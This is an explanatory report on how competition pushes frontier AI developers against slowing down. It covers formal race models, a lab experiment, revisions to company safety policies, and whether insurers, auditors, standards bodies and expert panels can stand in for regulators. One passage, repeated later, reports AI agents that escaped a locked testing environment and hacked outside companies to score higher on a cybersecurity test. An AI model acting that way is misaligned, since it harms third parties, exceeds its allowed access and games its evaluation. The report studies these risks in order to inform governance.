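# Competitive pressure against slowing AI, and whether insurers, auditors, standards bodies and experts can make up for weak regulation

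## The problem: who could slow AI, and why outsiders are asked to help

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately setting the pace of the whole field.

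The signatories build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies work at that level, and senior people signed from the four best known: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They worry most that AI systems may soon build the next AI systems, so that capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Two months after signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

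A developer can slow its own work at any time. Several developers could agree to slow together, a government could order the companies within its borders to slow down, or governments could make a treaty. Competitive pressure makes all of these harder, and there is also the question of who should be trusted with the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that the executive calling for a slower race was then winning it. These concerns have led to interest in people who are neither developers nor officials. Insurers, auditors, standards bodies and expert panels already help restrain other dangerous industries, and Amodei's own plan relies on outside evaluators to confirm that companies take the time they promise to take.

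### Slowing, pausing and pacing

A company can slow down by delaying development, for example by postponing the training of a more capable model, or by delaying deployment, which means holding back a finished model. Anthropic has done both. It put off the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and also paused model launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Some companies' written safety policies treat the two steps separately. Under Meta's framework, as summarized in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the company does not release a model rated "high" risk and stops developing one rated "critical".

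Delaying deployment may not slow development at all, because a company that withholds a finished model from customers can still use it in-house, even to build the successor. Harm can also occur before release, so a check at the point of sale can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment. They had hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

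People who want AI development to slow also disagree about how much. A pause stops the development of more capable models for a time. Pacing limits capability gains to a rate that safety work can keep up with, and in Amodei's words it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause needs more formal arrangements, because its designers have to settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* pointed out in June 2026. At that time Anthropic wanted the world to have both options, and expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while still arguing for a slower pace.

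Critics who want a full stop see pacing as hardly a change. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first took Amodei to be proposing about 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 when the concrete offer turned out to be a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The companies may also disagree among themselves. The leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026, but Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wondered whether they meant the same thing by "slow".

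### Who gains from speed and who bears the harm

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, illustrates this with a car recall. In 2018, a possible brake fault led to the recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles. The fault could have hurt the people inside, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had bought nothing from Volkswagen and could not have protected themselves by choosing another brand.

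A frontier developer that moves first keeps most of the gain. It may win a larger share of the market, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent, much of it at rivals' expense. If one company waits six weeks, the public may well get a similar product from a competitor at about the same time, so the company that waited is the main loser. A serious failure can harm many more people, including those who never used the product and future generations, who cannot penalise anyone. Some losses would also exceed what the company could ever pay, and because it can lose no more than it owns, it has little financial reason to weigh the damage beyond that amount.

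Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model six weeks early is worth 100 to its developer and adds an expected harm of 300, of which the developer bears a tenth, or 30, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The developer gains 70 overall, so it releases the model early, even though society as a whole loses 200.

Delay harms outsiders too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slowdown across the whole field could postpone cures along with dangers. The externality makes a developer's own profit a poor guide to how fast AI should advance, but it doesn't determine the right speed.

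Markets correct part of the problem, because buyers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones will pay more for the safe ones, and accidents damage reputations. Askell and colleagues doubted that buyers of AI can tell, since even specialists struggle to explain what a neural network does. Sellers may also underinvest in safety even when buyers can tell how safe a product is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. The provider may spend too little on safety because it collects only part of the benefit. The model covers everyday errors, such as unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes, in which most victims would have no dealings with the provider.

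### The prisoner's dilemma between two developers

Competition adds a second problem, which would exist even if only the industry were at risk. Axios described the labs' position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than they could have been. Suppose two developers each choose once, at the same time, whether to be careful or to cut safety work and go faster. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

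| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A expects B to be careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 5 by cutting corners, because it then reaches the market first. If A expects B to cut corners, A gets 0 by being careful, because it pays for the safety work and loses the race, and 1 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners in both cases. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. A promise made beforehand does not help, because a developer who believes the other's promise gains by breaking its own.

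This can happen without either developer being reckless, as long as each acts on what it expects the other to do. With more than two companies, the same logic produces a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because it expects the others to. One company cuts its safety work to get ahead, and the others cut theirs to catch up. As Askell and colleagues observed, the companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

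How well the game fits frontier AI depends mainly on two payoffs, the 5 for cutting alone and the 0 for being careful alone. Amodei, quoted by Lotz, estimated that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a six-week delay uses up a good part of a lead, and a developer that is careful alone loses a lot. But Askell and colleagues conceded that the first company to market does not always win, because later entrants can build on the leader's research and act on better information. If cutting alone brought only 2, a developer that trusted its rival to be careful would be careful too, and the only difficulty would be trust. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also acknowledges that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome, so competition does not always reduce safety. The game also has only one round, whereas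 real developers face each other again with every new model.

The dilemma and the externality need different remedies. The table shows only the two companies' payoffs. If they made a deal and kept it, each would receive 3, but they would have chosen the level of care that suited them, without accounting for harm to anyone else. Some dilemmas between companies even benefit the public. A price war, for example, hurts every seller but lowers prices for buyers. So even if AI developers kept a pact, it might still not make outsiders safe enough.

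### What a regulator supplies

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that this is because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have made companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. The regulator contributes in four ways. It gathers information by demanding tests and records that a company would never show a rival. It sets a common rule, so every competitor knows what counts as careful and has to pay for it. It penalises those who break the rule. It can also stop a product by refusing approval or ordering a withdrawal.

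These powers change the game between the two developers. With the payoffs above, a fine of more than 2 for cutting safety makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Cutting safety alone then brings less than 3, and cutting it alongside the rival brings less than the 0 that a careful company would get. But if the regulator detects only half of the violations, the fine must exceed 4 to have the same effect on average, and if it detects none, no fine is large enough. The common rule makes each company less afraid of being careful alone, provided it believes the other will have to comply. The power to stop removes the option of cutting safety, which matters most where the harm would be too great for any fine to repair.

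Frontier AI is hard to regulate in this way. Regulators know less about the models than developers do, and without accurate information they may be too strict or too lax. Companies can move to another country, and rules can lag behind the technology. Askell and colleagues gave these reasons in 2019, when little regulation was aimed at AI. The EU, South Korea and California have since passed laws, but much of the governance of frontier AI still relies on companies' voluntary policies. To make up for a weak regulator, an outside body has to supply the same information, common rule, penalty and power to stop, or supply some of them and get the rest from elsewhere.

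### The outside bodies, and four questions to ask of them

An insurer covers certain losses in return for a premium, so it can lose money if a client is careless. It can charge more for risky practices, attach conditions to its cover or refuse to insure a company. One suggestion from the 272 experts in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is that AI developers could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and use it to police one another and set minimum standards.

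Auditors check a company's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that the public does not have. Unlike insurers, they have no stake in the loss if something goes wrong. Amodei's "embedded evaluators" are outside assessors who would do similar work more continuously, with lasting, employee-like access. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes teams with offices, access badges and company laptops, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting them. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent, although those supervisors act for a regulator and can call on its powers.

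A standards body writes requirements that someone else can use to check a product or an organisation. The best-known is the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them a condition of something a company wants.

Expert panels bring specialists together to weigh the evidence on a question and report what they find. The panel behind the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies). The panel advises the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on content. Its members gave only technical feedback, and the panel endorses no particular policy.

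How far any of these bodies can stand in for a regulator depends on what it can see, judge and stop, and on who pays it.

A body may see only a company's published reports, or it may also see internal records and training runs in progress. Wider access matters because trouble can begin long before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped.

Judging an AI company's safety requires a standard and the skill to apply it. An assessor with full access might establish that a company followed its own safety policy and still not know whether the policy makes the model safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as of February 2026 companies' safety frameworks typically lacked the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and there were no standardised external audits.

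A body might have the power to halt a training run or block a release, or it might only be able to withhold a certificate or publish a warning. A body that can delay deployment may have no power over development.

The developer, its customers, the state or a donor must pay for this checking. A funder can usually withdraw its money, so a body that depends on one funder has a reason to keep that funder happy.

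## How competition changes the choice between speed and safety: the economic models

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer can only be careful or cut corners. In formal models of AI races, developers choose how much safety to give up, how fast to advance or when to release a product. These models can therefore show how the pressure to cut corners depends on factors such as the distance between rivals, the number of companies and the size of the prize. All of them simplify heavily, and several of their results reverse when one assumption changes.

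### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a level of skill at building AI, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. Once a team has won, the other teams' precautions do not affect this risk.

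Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. The follower can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. Suppose the leader has chosen safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times what that success is worth to the follower. If it undercuts the leader, by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, it wins and can expect almost s − Δ. Undercutting pays when

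s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader would be overtaken if it set its safety above Δ/e, and going lower would add risk without helping it win. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it lets the leader win and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if it undercuts the leader's safety, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. If enmity is 0.1, the leader can be completely safe. A larger gap also lets the leader be safer. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can take every precaution.

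Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this outcome without planning it, each cutting its safety a little in response to the other's last cut. A race is most dangerous when the teams are close and badly want to beat each other. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests a small gap, though the model gives no way to convert months into values of Δ.

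### Why more firms usually means more speed

To compare races with different numbers of teams, Armstrong and colleagues let chance set each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting. They also varied what the teams know. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
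|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row. When capabilities are public, one reason is that the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, enmity is low and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

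Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result in a different way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

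To see why, suppose for simplicity that a firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals always wins, so going faster only gets it the prize sooner. If there are two equal firms and one speeds up by 10%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52.4%, a relative gain of almost 5%. With ten equal firms, the same increase in speed raises its chance from 10% to about 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%. Speeding up therefore improves a firm's chance proportionally more when it has more rivals, while it need not give up any more safety to do so.

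When the number of firms in the model exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region". In that model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy.

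The critical number also matters for proposals to limit AI companies' computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but if there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on precautions. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

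### How much of the race comes from the prize

Firms race partly because the winner gets more, and partly because each firm bears only some of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

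Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it, and calls this amount the lab's hurdle. A common rule that slows every lab equally leaves nobody behind, so the only cost is waiting longer for the profits. Gan sets that cost, r, at 0.25% a month. For a lab that is racing, the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs, κ = 7.5% a month and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The first term is three times r because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second comes from the prize. A racing lab therefore turns down many months of delay that all three labs would accept together.

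Gan calculated what this would mean for the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
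| Three labs, no advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint profits | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the prize high enough for three labs to race at that speed. The table shows how large the effect of competition could be if the scenario were roughly right, but its figures are not forecasts. If the labs could delay by no more than 12 months, even the best common rule would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

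How much of the extra risk is attributed to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards eliminates only 39% of the difference. The prize and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, so a policy that weakens either one also weakens the effect of the other.

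In Gan's model, labs also offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But they would speed up, and the risk would be 66%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. In the model, audits could lower the risk by making labs put more effort into safety, but they would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

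If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Labs are far from doing this. They publish late and keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever the labs publish.

### When slowing down alone pays

A company that slows down alone gives up some of its chance of winning. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, its rivals may slow down too if its commitment is credible, meaning that they believe it will not quietly speed up again. They then feel less pressure and shift resources towards safety, which lowers the risk for everyone. The company benefits overall if this reduction in risk is worth more to it than the chance of winning it gave up.

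The rivals may not respond that way. In Gan's model, a rival whose odds have improved has more to lose from a catastrophe, but may also find the prize easier to win. When N labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or not. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but it has to be more than 3 times that value with three labs and more than 15 times with five. Below that level, the rivals speed up. Gan's main example has three labs and a prize exactly 3 times that value, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. A bigger slowdown makes them slow part of the way, but it reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three would.

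Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the model sums up in a single number, the effective hazard:

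- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm does best by doing what the other does.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still stable and constant racing is not, since the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so both firms would be better off pacing. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and both then keep pacing, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival races throughout, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while racing immediately earns it 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. The leader's choice therefore depends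 on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it lowers both boundaries, whereas Gan's labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stay safe by moving exactly as fast as safety knowledge does. When that knowledge advances quickly, they give up little growth by matching its pace.

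The models also disagree about whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer. In the table from Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability run no risk, while two teams that know both capabilities run a 42% risk, because teams that know they are nearly level skimp on safety to win. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy can make pacing harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, the rival can build up a lead before anyone reacts, and at intermediate levels of risk a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide to frontier AI, because real companies can respond to what they learn, while Armstrong's teams choose only once. But Armstrong's result is still a reason for caution about publishing exact capability scores when two companies are nearly level.

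### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to fail

A company can also race by deploying a finished system before testing it properly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a system that may be unsafe. A firm can deploy now, which reveals whether the system is safe, or test privately and deploy later. If the system causes harm, the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. A firm that deploys first and whose system turns out to be safe keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

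Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns its owner 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs its owner 1. The expected value of deploying now is therefore 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 in the first period. With perfect private tests, the two firms would earn the most in total if both waited. But suppose a firm that deploys first keeps 80% of the market, instead of the 50% it would have if both deployed together. The extra 30 percentage points are worth having only if both systems are safe, because a firm with the only safe system gets the whole market anyway.

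The firms' choices then depend on how similar the two systems are. If they are so alike that both are safe or neither is, the chance that both are safe is 45%, and the head start is worth 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. That is more than the expected loss of 0.10, so each firm deploys early whatever the other does. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is about 20%, and the head start is worth about 0.06. Neither firm would then go first alone. But a firm that expects its rival to deploy early will do the same, because the two would share the market and the loss, and each firm's expected loss would be only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. If the first firm kept only 70% of the market, the head start would be worth about 0.04, and both would wait.

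Similar technology can also have the opposite effect when private tests are unreliable, because a firm can then learn more by watching what happens to its rival. Suppose the two systems are identical and have a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and the first firm to deploy keeps 60% of the market. If both deploy early, each expects to earn 0.10. If only one deploys early, it expects 0.04, while the firm that waits expects 0.16 because it enters only if its rival's system proves safe. Each firm therefore waits for the other to take the risk, and each expects 0.092, slightly less than if both had deployed early.

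Choi and colleagues count this as a distortion because it lowers the firms' combined profits, but the public might still prefer it. In their model, it is best not to deploy early when a failure would do very great damage to society and the two periods count about equally.

In the same model, holding companies liable for the harm they cause may not be enough. If consumers gain as much from a safe system as its owner does, a monopolist will deploy at the socially best time when it has to pay for half of the damage from an unsafe one. If it had to pay for all of the damage, it would deploy too late, because it receives only half of the benefit. With two firms, the right level of liability corrects their joint incentives, but each can still gain by deploying before the other. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages, for example by supporting open-source AI, and say that direct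 regulation may be necessary where that fails.

### Which assumptions matter most

The models differ in what a firm can choose and in who suffers when something goes wrong.

| Model | What each firm chooses | What being ahead brings | Whose value a disaster destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its level of safety | The first AI, and with it the full prize | Every team's |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to split resources between speed and safety | A better chance of reaching AGI first | Every firm's |
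| Gan | How much computing power goes to capability research | Better odds of a prize, on top of value each lab keeps anyway | Every lab's |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its speed at each moment | Higher profits for as long as the lead lasts | Both firms' |
| Choi and colleagues | When to deploy | A larger share of the market | The public's, and part of the deploying firm's |

Most of the pressure in these models comes from the advantage of being first. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms would have no reason to deploy before perfect tests were finished if the early entrant kept no more than half of the market. In Gan's model, the risk from three racing labs falls from 75% to 49% when an early arrival counts for half as much. Choi and colleagues give two reasons besides the difficulty of switching to expect a large advantage in AI. Leaders collect data from their users, and they can use their own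 models to build better ones. Choi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the advantage from data may be weaker in some markets.

The waiting-to-learn effect occurs only if a rival's failure leaves the other firm unharmed. No firm can use the lessons of a catastrophe that ruins everyone, so the effect fits faulty products better than a loss of control over AI. Shared disasters also make racing worse. *Racing to the Precipice* sets every team's payoff in a disaster to zero, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, so staying out of the race does not protect the follower. In the two-team example, suppose instead that a failure harmed only the team that caused it, and the other team still received 1 − e. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower would be sure of 0.5 if it stayed behind, so it would undercut the leader only if s − 0.1 were more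 than 0.5. The leader could then keep its safety at 0.6 instead of 0.2.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential, because a firm pays damages only if it deploys, while the shared catastrophe threatens it either way. Liability would work this way only if the firm could pay the damages or had to pay something before the disaster.

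Some of the models also assume that precautions slow a firm down, and none in the table includes customers who pay more for a more carefully built product. In the example with two teams, suppose customers' preference for safe products offset half of what a team loses by taking precautions. The follower would have to cut its safety by 0.2 instead of 0.1 to get ahead, and the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. If customers offset 80% of the loss, the leader could be completely safe. This only works if customers can recognise a safe system, which Askell and colleagues doubted.

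### What people do in a race game

Few experiments have tested whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, but only players who won or tied faced this risk. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

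Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players facing a 90% maximum risk would choose the safe option more often than those facing 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk, which they measured separately, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players reacted to their opponent. In the most detailed analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8, with other factors at their baseline. This resembles the small steps downwards that Armstrong and colleagues described, and fits the range in which Fudenberg and Koh's firms each do best by matching the other.

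The evidence is weaker for the claim behind the study's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. The effect of a player's position was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also applied to rounds in which both players had just chosen the safe option. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

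The study's design also limits what we can conclude about AI companies. Every volunteer faced a competitor under the same rules, so the study cannot show how much more safely people would have played without a competitor. A player's unsafe choices endangered only that player's own winnings, whereas in most of the models one developer's failure ruins everyone.

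## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

How AI companies behaved in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence of real competitive pressure than a laboratory game, because a company has investors, suppliers, customers and staff who can make a delay expensive, and volunteers in an experiment don't. But company behavior is harder to interpret. A company that shortens its safety tests may be responding to a rival, may have found a quicker way to test, or may simply have careless managers.

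### How the pressure reaches a decision

Investors fund frontier developers because they expect fast growth. In late September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In the same week, the press obtained Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. In it, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning helps protect a company if shareholders later sue, so it is weak evidence of restraint. Managers who slow down still have to justify the delayed growth to investors.

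Spending on data centres adds to the pressure. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Many of these payments fall due whether or not a new model is ready. In a hypothetical case, a developer that owed $52 billion a year for computing power would pay $6 billion during a six-week delay. It could still use the chips to serve existing customers or run safety experiments, but it would wait longer for income from the new model.

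One reason companies want to be first is that some customers find it hard to switch, but customers who switch easily also add to the pressure, because they can leave a company that falls behind. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models in September 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. That pace is consistent with a fear of losing customers, but outsiders cannot tell how many customers OpenAI would have lost on a slower schedule.

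The risk of losing staff can push AI companies to speed up or to slow down. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). People with such skills can easily raise money elsewhere, so an employer that shelves ambitious work risks losing them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, softened the loss by investing in the new firm. But moving fast can also drive people away. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, and several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Some of them argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which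 AI models build more capable successors.

### Safety policies before and after revision

Companies' written safety policies show more clearly how they expect to respond to a careless rival. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would need. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

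Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's promise always had an exception for competitors, which the company widened in 2024. OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025.

| Policy | If the company cannot provide the required protections | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
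| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause | Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Withhold the model, and at the highest risk level also halt development | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under certain conditions |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No promise to pause | Anthropic keeps its existing protections, but promises stronger ones only in limited circumstances |

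OpenAI's exception applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far competition could weaken safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

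Anthropic's 2026 revision went further. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, the company started from a high level of protection and could go lower if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from a lower level and goes higher if rivals do so too, or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic no longer promises unilaterally to protect its most capable future models against theft by hostile states, and only recommends that the industry as a whole do so. The revision did not weaken any protection already in place, and it added regular public reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models.

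In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December 2026, the company promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

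Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research is about to double the pace of AI progress. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, where the formal models predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

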